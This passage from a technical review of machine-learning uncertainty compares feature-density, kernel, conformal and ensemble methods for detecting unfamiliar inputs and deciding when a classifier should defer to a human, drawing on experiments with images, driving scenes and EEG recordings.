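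Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared feature space and had no training specific to ImageNet. Such a model can compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of other names. If a(x, t) is the exponentiated similarity between image x and name t, the familiarity score is

s(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / ( Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_other a(x, t) ).

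An image that matches one of the other names much better than any known class gets a score near zero. The result depended heavily on the list:

| Other names | OOD images wrongly accepted, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| None (best logit score) | 77.8% |
| General vocabulary, chosen to be far from the known classes | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
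| The correct names of the OOD objects | 13.8% |

With the correct names, the best model accepted only 6.0% of the OOD images. The features of these models therefore contain most of the information needed to recognise the unfamiliar objects, though this does not show that the features of ordinary classifiers do. The difficulty is again selection, because the developer would have to know the names of the unfamiliar objects in advance. Using names suggested by a language model is a practical substitute, and it lowered the share of wrongly accepted images for every model. With these names, a model would probably reject the dog, because a dog is an obvious relative of a cat, but the models still accepted more than half of the images in this benchmark.

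## Whether low density measures lack of knowledge

Suppose a network gives unfamiliar inputs unfamiliar features, and the fitted density exactly matches the distribution of the training features. Low density at an input then means that similar examples are rare in the training data. Epistemic uncertainty, however, is about how far the prediction may be from the truth because the network has seen too little data. The link between the two is clearest for a simple classifier that averages the labels of nearby examples. It is weaker for a neural network, and in some cases absent.

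### Adding the missing example

Mukhoti and colleagues justify using density with their working definition of epistemic uncertainty, under which the uncertainty at an input falls when that input is added to the training set. Adding an example in an empty region raises the density there, so density appears to meet the definition automatically.

With a Gaussian fit, adding a training example can raise the density at that point only slightly. If 1,000 values of a single feature have mean 0 and variance 1, the fitted density at 5 is 0.0000015. Adding one example at 5 raises it only to 0.0000020, because one example in a thousand hardly changes the mean or the variance. With a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every training point, the density at 5 rises about fiftyfold if the bumps have standard deviation 0.5. DDU could still meet the definition, because retraining on the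 new example may move that example's features towards those of its class.

Evidence for the link between low density and lack of knowledge also comes from a method that does not compute a density. In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) trained a Bayesian neural network to estimate the brightness of a spot in a noisy image. For each image, they sampled the network's weights 100 times and used the spread of the answers as epistemic uncertainty. The spread was small for images without a spot, which all looked alike and made up half of the training set. It was largest for images with moderately bright spots. These images varied most with the spot's position, so a new one was less likely to resemble a training image.

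### A formula from kernel regression

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, replace the softmax layer with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a weighted vote among training examples. The estimated probability of class c at features z is

p̂(c | z) = Σ_{i in class c} K(z − zᵢ) / Σ_{all i} K(z − zᵢ).

The kernel K gives nearby examples more weight, and a bandwidth h sets how fast the weight falls with distance. With two classes, let η be the true probability of the first class at z. For a large training set and a suitable bandwidth, the error of the estimate is roughly Gaussian with mean zero and variance

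τ²(z) = κ · η(1 − η) / ( N · p(z) ),

where N is the number of training examples, p(z) is their density and κ depends only on the kernel. This is the variance of an ordinary poll. The quantity N · p(z) / κ acts as the number of voters near z, and η(1 − η) measures how much they disagree. If η is 0.8, then 100 voters give a standard deviation of 0.04 and 4 voters give 0.2.

To turn this into a measure of epistemic uncertainty, Kotelevskii and colleagues split the probability of a wrong prediction into two parts. The aleatoric part is min(η, 1 − η), the probability that even the best possible classifier would be wrong. The epistemic part is the excess risk, the additional error from an imperfect estimate. It is at most 2|p̂ − η|, a bound that averages about 1.6 · τ(z). Epistemic uncertainty on this measure is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the density, which is the best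 theoretical support for density scores.

The formula also includes label noise, which a density score omits. The factor η(1 − η) is 0.25 where the classes are equally likely and about 0.01 where one has a probability of 0.99. An input with a clear label therefore has the same uncertainty as an ambiguous one at about one twenty-fifth of the density. Ranking inputs by density matches ranking them by τ only if the noise is similar everywhere.

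A further problem is that the algorithm of Kotelevskii and colleagues estimates the noise, η(1 − η), from the same vote. Suppose a digit classifier is given an image of a shoe whose nearest neighbours are all 3s. The estimated noise and the epistemic uncertainty are then both zero, however far away those neighbours are, although density alone would flag the shoe as unfamiliar. The variance formula describes the effect of noisy labels on a vote but not the bias from using the labels of distant examples, which is the main danger with a shoe.

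Their comparison with DDU on the two moons data does not settle which score is better, because they mapped total uncertainty, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, for their own method but only density for DDU. With 2,000 training points, the two methods gave similar maps. With 200, DDU's map became rough and missed the uncertain region between the crescents, while theirs did not.

An ordinary output layer is also not a vote among neighbours. It fits one set of weights to all the data, as linear regression does. In linear regression with noise variance s², the variance of a prediction is approximately

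(s²/N) · (1 + D²),

where D is the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all the training features. Suppose half of the examples lie at −3 and half at 3, so the mean is 0 and the variance is 9. Linear regression is most certain at 0, where there are no examples, because a straight line through both groups pins down the value between them. A kernel estimate is least certain there. Each is right under its own assumption about how the function behaves in the gap, so the amount of knowledge that a dataset provides at a point depends on the model as well as on the density.

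### The missing sample size

A density does not depend on N, unlike both variance formulas. Suppose one hospital trains a classifier on 100 patients and another trains one on 10,000 patients from the same population, and 1% of the patients in each training set resemble a new patient. Ideal density fits would give the new patient the same score in both hospitals, even though the first classifier was trained on one similar patient and the second on 100. With η = 0.8, the standard deviation of the vote is 0.4 in the first hospital and 0.04 in the second.

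The fitted density can stay almost the same when the amount of evidence doubles. If a class has 100 examples and a second sample of 100 happens to have exactly the same features, adding the second sample leaves the class mean unchanged and shrinks the covariance by only 0.5%.

A density can even fall while knowledge stays constant, because it must integrate to one. Suppose two classes have 1,000 examples each, and a developer adds 8,000 examples of the second. The first class now makes up 10% of the data instead of 50%, so DDU's density around it falls to a fifth of its previous value, although the classifier still has the same 1,000 examples of that class.

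These problems do not affect AUROC for a single trained network, because N is then the same for every input. They matter when a developer compares scores before and after collecting data, uses one threshold for several models, or wants to know whether a dataset is large enough.

Posterior Network restores the count. Charpentier and colleagues multiply each class density by the number of examples in the class, as described earlier, and add 1 to each resulting pseudo-count. With C classes, the predicted probability of class c is

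( 1 + N · p(z) · p(c | z) ) / ( C + N · p(z) ).

The model also gives a distribution over possible class probabilities, which narrows as the pseudo-counts grow. The table shows both for two classes when the densities alone imply a probability of 0.9 for the first class.

| Total pseudo-count N · p(z) | Predicted probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
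| 20 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

With ten times as much data from the same population, an input moves down one row, from 2 to 20 or from 20 to 200, but its density stays the same. The standard deviations in the last two rows match those of votes among 20 and 200 neighbours, respectively.

Charpentier and colleagues describe N as a certainty budget that the model spreads over the feature space. Earlier networks predicted such counts directly, with no limit on their total. They became more confident far from the data when trained without out-of-distribution examples.

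The count is reliable only if the examples are independent. Copying every file in a dataset would double the pseudo-counts without adding evidence, and consecutive video frames are nearly copies. Density is better here because the duplication doesn't change it.

Posterior Network restores the count, but it performed poorly in the ImageNet experiments of the *probly* benchmark. It was among the worst methods at detecting far-OOD inputs. It also did worse than a plain network at selective prediction, in which a model makes no prediction on its most uncertain inputs and is scored on its accuracy on the rest. The count cannot explain the poor OOD result, because a constant factor does not change how a model ranks inputs by total pseudo-count. Poor features or a poor density fit are more likely causes.

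### Does density rise with more training data?

In the earlier experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large subsets of two datasets, and the average log density of test images rose as the subsets grew. This appears to contradict the argument about sample size. The table compares the log densities with the disagreement within an ensemble trained on the same data.

| Training data | Images per class | Average log density | Ensemble disagreement |
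|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST, 1% | about 120 | −270 trillion | 0.048 |
| Dirty-MNIST, 2% | about 240 | −79 trillion | 0.045 |
| Dirty-MNIST, 10% | about 1,200 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | about 500 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | about 1,000 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 5,000 | −325 | 0.048 |

The values in the trillions are probably numerical artefacts of the singular covariance matrices. With 120 images per class and 512 features, the estimated variance is zero in at least 393 directions. A log density of −270 trillion requires a squared distance of about 540 trillion, or 1.4 trillion for each of those directions. If a test image deviates by 0.1 in each direction, the computer must have divided by a variance of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is the size of a rounding error.

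But a singular covariance cannot be the whole explanation. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, each class has about 500 images, which is also too few for 512 features. At least 13 directions have no estimated variance, and using the same tiny number as their variance would give a log density of about −9 trillion instead of −1,715. The two runs may have added different constants to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to make it invertible. If so, the size of the jump on Dirty-MNIST depends on the constant used and is weak evidence about what the network learned.

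The CIFAR-10 figures don't show that density measures the amount of evidence, though they look more reasonable. More data makes the estimated mean and covariance more accurate, which raises the density of new inputs. For ideal Gaussian features, this effect would raise the average log density by about 170 when going from 1,000 to 5,000 images per class, but the observed rise was 965. Much of the remaining 800 could come from a change of scale between the networks. If the second network's features were five times smaller in every direction, its log densities would be about 820 higher.

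Mukhoti and colleagues also report that negative log density correlates with ensemble disagreement, at 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation comes from the three averages in the table. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.96, positive or negative, about a fifth of the time. Also, any two quantities that both change steadily with the amount of data will correlate strongly.

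A better test would keep one feature extractor fixed and fit the density to increasingly large samples. In theory, the average log density would level off. For ideal Gaussian features, unlimited data would add only about 16 to the average reached with 5,000 images per class. By contrast, the variance of a vote among neighbours would keep halving each time the dataset doubled.

### Low density and a correct answer

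In the two-variable example from van Amersfoort and colleagues, only the first variable affects the label, so an input can be rare without being harder to classify. If the variables are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the log density of the inputs is about −2.3 at (1, 0) and about −500,000 at (1, 1000). A classifier that uses only the first variable is equally accurate at both points.

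Whether the second point should count as unknown depends on whether the variable is a medical measurement or the temperature on a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so any score computed only from the training data and the input must also be the same. This applies to both ensembles and densities.

The distance constraints in DUQ and DDU encourage the network to keep the second variable, so the point looks unfamiliar. This caution is useful for the medical measurement but causes a needless deferral for the planet. In active learning, it would also waste a label, because labeling (1, 1000) would lower the density-based uncertainty there without improving the classifier.

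### High density and a wrong answer

Density can also be high where the classifier is wrong, as can happen when the labelling rule changes. Suppose a clinic trains a classifier to flag high blood pressure, with a threshold of 140, and later lowers the threshold to 130. Patients with a reading of 135 are common in the training data, so their density is high, but the classifier still labels them all normal, which is now incorrect.

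The kernel formula excludes this case because Kotelevskii and colleagues assume that the probability of each label given the input is the same in training and in use, so only the frequency of different inputs can change. Under that assumption, the best classifier stays the best, and the only risk is estimating it poorly where data are scarce. A score based on inputs alone cannot detect that the assumption has failed, because the inputs look the same. New labels would reveal the failure, so the resulting error reflects a lack of knowledge in the ordinary sense.

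### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise an objection that applies even to an exact density. An invertible function f changes the coordinates of a point without losing information, but it changes the density:

p_new( f(x) ) = p(x) / |det J(x)|.

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands volume there. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it brings them together.

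A variable with a standard Gaussian distribution has a density of 0.40 at 0 and 0.004 at 3. Replacing each value by the share of the distribution below it turns 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.9987. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 at both points. The same construction works in any number of dimensions, one coordinate at a time.

Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. An invertible map that changes only one coordinate can give the points almost any ranking by density, including the reverse of the original. In two or more dimensions, a map can also swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar point without changing the overall distribution. Training features to follow a standard Gaussian therefore does not guarantee that unusual inputs end up in its tails.

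They also give an example with ordinary pixel values. In an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all pixels are shades of black, which fill a cube with sides of length 10 in colour space. About one in a thousand is white, and the white values fill a cube with sides of length 1. (The article prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the argument only works with 1/1001.) White is a thousand times rarer than black but occupies a thousandth of the volume, so the two have the same density. The colour with the lowest density is a dark grey that the eye can hardly tell from black.

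The objection means that two neural networks can make identical predictions and still have different density scores. A developer could apply an invertible map to the features and undo it just before the output layer. Every prediction would stay the same, but the ranking of inputs by density could change completely. The ranking changes only if the map expands some regions more than others. Stretching or rotating the whole space preserves the ranking because it multiplies all densities by the same factor.

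A bi-Lipschitz constraint limits this distortion. If f scales all distances by factors between L₁ and L₂, and both spaces have d dimensions, the ratio of the densities at two points can change by a factor of at most (L₂/L₁)ᵈ. This rules out the arbitrary rankings of Le Lan and Dinh, but the limit is weak when d is large. With 512 dimensions and L₂/L₁ = 1.1, the log densities of two points can shift by up to 49 relative to each other, while the log densities of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of only 16 if the features are Gaussian. With the loose bounds calculated earlier for ten residual blocks, the shift could exceed 5,600. The constraint also ties distances between features to pixel-space distances between images, which depend on the camera and the image format.

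Another reply is that anomaly detection looks for rare inputs and epistemic uncertainty concerns poorly understood ones, and these are the same only when data are limited. Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on coordinates. But with unlimited data, epistemic uncertainty disappears wherever the density is above zero. If a type of image makes up one in a million of a trillion training examples, it is rare, but the network has seen a million of them. With limited data, a learner has to generalise from some examples to others, and its coordinates help determine which examples it generalises between. For a vote among neighbours, the relevant density is in the coordinates that define the neighbours. For a neural network, it is in the coordinates in which the network generalises, which its last-layer features may only approximate.

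Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the density by that of a background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same determinant, which cancels in the ratio. The relative Mahalanobis distance has this form, although a nonlinear change of coordinates would alter its Gaussian fits. The ratio requires an explicit assumption about what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh consider this an advantage, because a plain density score also makes such an assumption by implicitly treating the background as uniform in the chosen coordinates.

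### Predicting the error directly

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, treat density as a clue to epistemic uncertainty instead of a measure of it. Like Kotelevskii and colleagues, they define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. If the true class probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and a network predicts 0.5 for each, its expected log loss is 0.69. The best possible expected loss is 0.50, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.19.

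Excess risk includes errors that remain when data are plentiful. Suppose a model can only fit straight lines and the true function is y = x² between −1 and 1. With unlimited, evenly spread data, the best line is flat at one third. Density is high everywhere and all models trained on the data agree, but the squared error is 0.11 at x = 0 and 0.44 at x = 1. Lahlou and colleagues criticise ensembles and Bayesian methods for missing this error, known as misspecification, and density misses it too.

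Their method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), trains a second model to predict the first one's loss. With a fixed training set, it has these steps:

1. Compute the main model's loss on each example of a held-out validation set.
2. Train the second model to predict that loss from the input.
3. Subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty.

Active learning complicates the second step because the main model's loss on an input usually drops once that input joins the training set. The second model therefore needs information about the current training set as well as the input. Lahlou and colleagues give it some or all of the following: the input itself, a flag for whether it is in the training set, the log density of the training data at that point, and the variance of the main model's predictions. In their tests, the input alone was not enough, and including it helped on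 some tasks and hurt on others. Density is useful here because it changes when new data arrive, which is the reason Mukhoti and colleagues give.

A learned error predictor needs labels, which density does not, but it can correct some of density's mistakes. If the validation set contains correctly predicted points like (1, 1000), the predictor can learn that low density in that direction is harmless. If the labels follow the clinic's new threshold, it can learn that readings between 130 and 140 now produce errors.

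The drawback is that the second model must also generalise. If a kind of input never appears in the validation set, the model has to guess its loss from other inputs, which is the difficulty that uncertainty scores are supposed to solve. The subtraction also requires a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. When none is available, Lahlou and colleagues use the whole predicted loss as a cautious upper limit on epistemic uncertainty, which makes an ambiguous digit look unknown, as it does in DUQ.

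### Competing definitions

Lahlou and colleagues note that researchers have not generally agreed on a definition of uncertainty. The choice matters because different definitions lead to different conclusions in the same situation.

| Situation | Feature density | Variance of a vote among neighbours | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant variable at 1,000, kept in the features | Very low | High | None |
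| Ten times as much data from the same population | Unchanged | Ten times lower | Usually lower |
| New labelling rule for common inputs | High | Low | High |
| Straight line fitted to a curve, unlimited data | High | Close to zero | Remains for the line |

The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as reducible is ambiguous in the last row, because more data would not help the straight line but a better model would. Lahlou and colleagues count both as ways of reducing ignorance. They also argue that the distinction between the two is blurred for neural networks, because new data can change which functions training can reach.

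The *probly* researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the learner's lack of knowledge about the true class probabilities at an input. To represent it, a model needs either a set of possible class probabilities or a distribution over them. Posterior Network provides such a distribution, but DDU provides only a density, and a log density of −1,700 does not translate into a range of plausible predictions. By this definition, density can at most be correlated with epistemic uncertainty.

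Having a distribution is also not enough to represent lack of knowledge. *probly* links Posterior Network's poor results to recent criticism that evidential methods, which learn such distributions directly, do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The benchmark therefore evaluates scores by how useful they are for particular tasks. For OOD detection, the typical case of ignorance is taken to be an input from a distribution the model has never seen. This favours the density view, because a score that flags the input (1, 1000) counts as correct even when the second variable is the temperature on a distant planet and the network's prediction is right.

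## Turning the score into a decision to ask for help

To use an uncertainty score for deferral, a developer has to choose a threshold, which AUROC does not determine. Developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar inputs to tune it on, but they can measure how often a threshold would defer familiar inputs and choose one that keeps these false alarms rare.

### Setting the threshold on familiar data

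For DDU, the threshold could be the log density that 99% of familiar inputs exceed. A system that defers every input below that threshold will raise a false alarm on about 1% of familiar inputs. The share of unfamiliar inputs it will catch is unknown, because the threshold was set using only familiar ones.

The developer should compute this threshold on held-out data, because training examples lie closer to their class means than new examples do. A medical study by González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, shows the likely effect of using training data instead. They trained a network to outline lung damage in CT scans, fitted one Gaussian to features from the middle of the network, and set the threshold at the Mahalanobis distance that covered 95% of the training scans. The error rates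 they report imply that this threshold flagged 5 of the 39 familiar test scans, or 13% instead of the intended 5%. If the true rate were 5%, at least this many false alarms would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

The threshold missed 4% on 70 scans from two other collections. Six other scores, including softmax confidence, missed between 77% and 90% at thresholds chosen in the same way.

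### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns the comparison with held-out data into a guarantee. The developer sets aside n familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the density, and computes their uncertainty scores. For a new input with score s,

p = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

The system defers if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the developer will accept. Suppose n is 999 and α is 0.01. If 40 held-out scores are at least as high as the new one, p is 0.041 and the system acts on its own prediction. If only four are, p is 0.005 and it defers.

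The guarantee holds because a familiar input's score is equally likely to have any rank when grouped with the 999 held-out scores. The system defers only if the new score is among the ten highest of these 1,000, which happens 1% of the time, though ties can lower this rate. The features don't have to be Gaussian, and the density doesn't have to be accurate. With a badly fitted density, the false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the system may miss more unfamiliar inputs.

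The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which *probly* gives as the condition for conformal methods in general. Exchangeability means that the held-out and new familiar inputs would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Exchangeability fails if a hospital replaces its scanner after calibration, even if the network handles the new scans correctly. It can also fail if the held-out data are 999 consecutive frames of one video and the new input comes from another.

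The guaranteed rate is also an average over possible held-out sets. The actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points around 1% with 999 held-out inputs, and about 1 point with 99. The rate is also an average over familiar inputs, so a varied class may cause many more false alarms than a compact one. With fewer than 99 held-out inputs, p is always above 0.01, so a system that defers only when p is 0.01 or lower would never defer.

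### How often a request for help is warranted

If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most requests for help can be needless even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a system has a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs, and one in every thousand inputs is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the system asks for help with 80 of them. It also asks for help with 999 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 80 of its 1,079 requests, or about 7%, concern an unfamiliar input. A person who receives these requests may stop checking them carefully.

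This problem is easy to miss on benchmarks because they contain so many unfamiliar inputs. The *probly* benchmark uses equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, and with that mix 99% of the same system's requests for help would be warranted.

A stricter threshold can make more of the system's requests for help warranted, but it also catches fewer unfamiliar inputs. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the system still caught 80% of unfamiliar inputs, 44% of its requests would be warranted. If the detection rate also fell by half, to 40%, then 29% of requests would be warranted, and the system would miss 60 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs instead of 20.

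False alarms also accumulate when an agent, such as a robot or a program that browses the web, checks the score before every step. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and independent steps, the probability of at least one needless request in a familiar task of 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Lowering this to 5% would require a rate of about 0.05% per step, and a conformal p-value that small needs about 2,000 held-out steps.

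Successive steps are usually similar, however, so false alarms tend to cluster. If the steps came in blocks of ten that always gave the same result, only about 10% of tasks would contain a needless request. Tasks would still average one false alarm each, because the affected tasks would have ten or more.

Calibrating on whole tasks avoids assuming that steps are independent. The developer runs the agent on held-out familiar tasks, records the highest score in each, and compares every score in a new task with these maxima. The conformal guarantee then limits the share of familiar tasks in which the agent asks for help needlessly. The guarantee requires the tasks to be exchangeable, and a 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration tasks.

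### Does the score predict errors?

A request for help is most useful when the network would otherwise have made a mistake, and networks can make mistakes on familiar inputs too. González and colleagues found that their threshold flagged some unfamiliar scans that the network had outlined well, and missed familiar scans that the network had outlined badly because the damaged areas were small or unusual.

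Postels and colleagues point out that a score can detect OOD inputs without reflecting the network's predictions. They therefore tested how well uncertainty scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones as the data gradually shift. They call this property calibration, although it depends only on how the scores rank predictions, not on whether confidence matches accuracy.

One of their measures is the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The other, the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), reflects the accuracy that remains after deferral. It takes these steps:

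1. Sort the predictions from most to least certain.
2. For each possible cut-off, divide the accuracy of the predictions up to that point by the overall accuracy.
3. Average these ratios and subtract 1.
4. Divide the result by the value for a perfect ordering.

The rAULC is about 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. For example, suppose a network makes four predictions and only the third most certain is wrong. The accuracies at the four cut-offs are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, and dividing them by the overall accuracy of 0.75 gives an average ratio of 1.139. If the wrong prediction were ranked last, the average would be 1.25. Subtracting 1 from each average and dividing the results gives an rAULC of 0.139/0.25, or about 0.56.

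Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and motion blur, to the test images at five strengths. The results in the table include the clean images and are averaged over the kinds of corruption.

| Method | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, rAULC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
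| Dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
| Posterior Network | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| Density after contrastive pretraining | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

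DDU's density was the worst predictor of errors in every column, although its network was as accurate on clean images as the softmax network. DUQ nearly matched softmax entropy in AUROC but had a lower rAULC. It failed to converge on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attribute to centroids made noisy by the small number of images per class. SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy in all four columns.

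DDU probably gets this result because its density does not depend on the prediction. A slight blur may lower the density of every image, including the many that the network still classifies correctly. A sharp photograph of a cat that looks like a dog may have a high density and still get the wrong label. SNGP instead derives its uncertainty from its class probabilities. DUQ's score also depends on the prediction, since it is the kernel value of the predicted class.

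This experiment is a harsh test of DDU for two reasons. It uses density alone, whereas DDU's two-step rule would use softmax entropy to detect the ambiguous cat. DDU was also unusually bad at separating CIFAR-10 from SVHN in this study, so a better-trained version might predict errors better.

### Street scenes and simulated driving

Postels and colleagues then moved to semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. DUQ did not converge on this task. For DDU, they fitted 20 Gaussians, one per class, to the features at each position of the feature map and interpolated the resulting scores to individual pixels.

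One test applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets. The other used a driving simulator, which allowed more realistic changes. The network trained on scenes from four simulated towns at midday. In the test scenes, the sun dropped step by step until it was just below the horizon, and the rain increased in four steps.

| Method | Street photographs, AUROC | Street photographs, rAULC | Simulated driving, AUROC | Simulated driving, rAULC |
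|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| Dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

In simulated driving, DDU's density was slightly worse than chance at identifying which pixels to distrust. The networks were similarly good at segmentation, so a failed classifier doesn't explain the result.

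In the driving results of Postels and colleagues, softmax entropy was marginally ahead of SNGP on both measures and had the highest rAULC of all six methods. This doesn't support their conclusion that SNGP consistently beats softmax entropy. There is better support for their advice against relying only on distances or densities in feature space when the score has to predict errors. Both density methods, DDU and MIR, did clearly worse than softmax entropy in both segmentation tests.

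### DUQ's rejection experiments

Van Amersfoort and colleagues had earlier tested deferral on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. In their first experiment, they combined the test sets of Fashion-MNIST (familiar clothing) and MNIST (unfamiliar handwritten digits) and rejected a growing share of the images, starting with those the network was least certain about. They measured accuracy on the rest, counting every prediction for a digit as wrong. A perfect system would reject all the digits and any misclassified clothing before other images.

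DUQ kept a higher accuracy than a deep ensemble, even though the ensemble classified clothing more accurately (93.6% against 92.4%). In the second experiment, with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two methods performed about equally. The test mixture contained about 26,000 house numbers from SVHN and 10,000 familiar images from CIFAR-10, so a classifier that rejected nothing could be right on at most 28% of them.

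Such mixtures give far more weight to OOD detection than most real uses would. If one input in a thousand were unfamiliar, a classifier with DUQ's 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would make about 68 mistakes on familiar inputs for every unfamiliar input. To reduce total mistakes, the score would mainly have to flag errors on familiar inputs. The unfamiliar input may still matter more if a mistake on it would be especially harmful.

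### Selective prediction in the 2026 benchmark

The *probly* benchmark tests selective prediction only on familiar images. Its score is the accuracy on the images the system keeps, averaged over all rejection rates. With an 80% accurate classifier, random rejection would score 0.80, and rejecting all the misclassified images first would score about 0.98. Unlike the rAULC, this score also rises when the classifier becomes more accurate.

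| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.995 |
| DUQ | | 0.992 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.991 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.997 |

DDU barely beat the plain network, but the benchmark used DDU's softmax entropy for rejection rather than its feature density, as it did in the active-learning test on CIFAR-10. The difference of 0.001 on ImageNet therefore comes from comparing the softmax outputs of two networks, one of which had DDU's changes to its feature extractor, and is not evidence about feature density.

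The benchmark used DUQ's kernel value to decide which inputs to reject, so DUQ's result does test its distance score. On CIFAR-10, that score was no better than the output of a plain network, though all the methods in the table scored so close to 1 that there was little room for improvement. SNGP did worse than the plain network on both datasets, unlike in the experiments of Postels and colleagues. Those experiments included corrupted images, and the benchmark's ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

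### Deferring medical recordings to an expert

In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) tested both OOD detection and its effect on decisions, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. They trained one network to recognise abnormal recordings and another to diagnose dementia. They created OOD inputs by altering the test recordings to mimic mistakes that could happen in a clinic, such as connecting electrodes in the wrong order or applying the wrong filter.

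The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis distance with a tied covariance.

| Change to the recording | Abnormality network | Dementia network |
|---|---|---|
| Different reference electrode | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.775 | 0.799 |
| Sampling rate of 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.541 | 0.519 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 0.285 | 0.153 |

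Weakening the low frequencies made recordings look more familiar than unaltered ones, and stronger filtering increased the effect. This may be because slow waves carry much of an EEG signal's power, so weakening them reduces the signal and may move its features closer to the class means, much as the Mahalanobis distance can fail to flag a plain black square as unfamiliar. A deferral threshold would send mostly unaltered recordings to an expert and leave the faulty ones to the model.

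For their deferral experiment, Bomatter and Gouk used a different OOD detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN). It trains a separate generative model on the recordings and does not use the classifier's features. They set its threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1% on held-out familiar recordings.

The system combined SITN with softmax confidence. It first converted the confidence into an estimated probability of being correct using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. It deferred a two-second segment of a recording if SITN flagged the segment or the estimated probability was below 60%. In the mixed test, half of the segments had the wrong sampling rate.

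| Deferral rule | Familiar, share answered | Familiar, accuracy | Mixed, share answered | Mixed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The mixed accuracy without deferral implies that the network was right on only 54.5% of the altered segments, where guessing would give 50%. SITN removed nearly all of these segments but hardly improved accuracy on familiar ones. Softmax confidence did the reverse. These results support DDU's separate checks for unfamiliarity and ambiguity, but not its use of feature density to check unfamiliarity.

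SITN's false-alarm rate was 1.5% instead of the intended 1%. This may be because segments from the same person resemble one another, and the test recordings came from different people than the held-out ones. A 20-minute recording contains 600 segments, so at this rate SITN would flag about nine of them on average. A clinic would therefore need a rule for whole recordings, much as an agent needs one for whole tasks.

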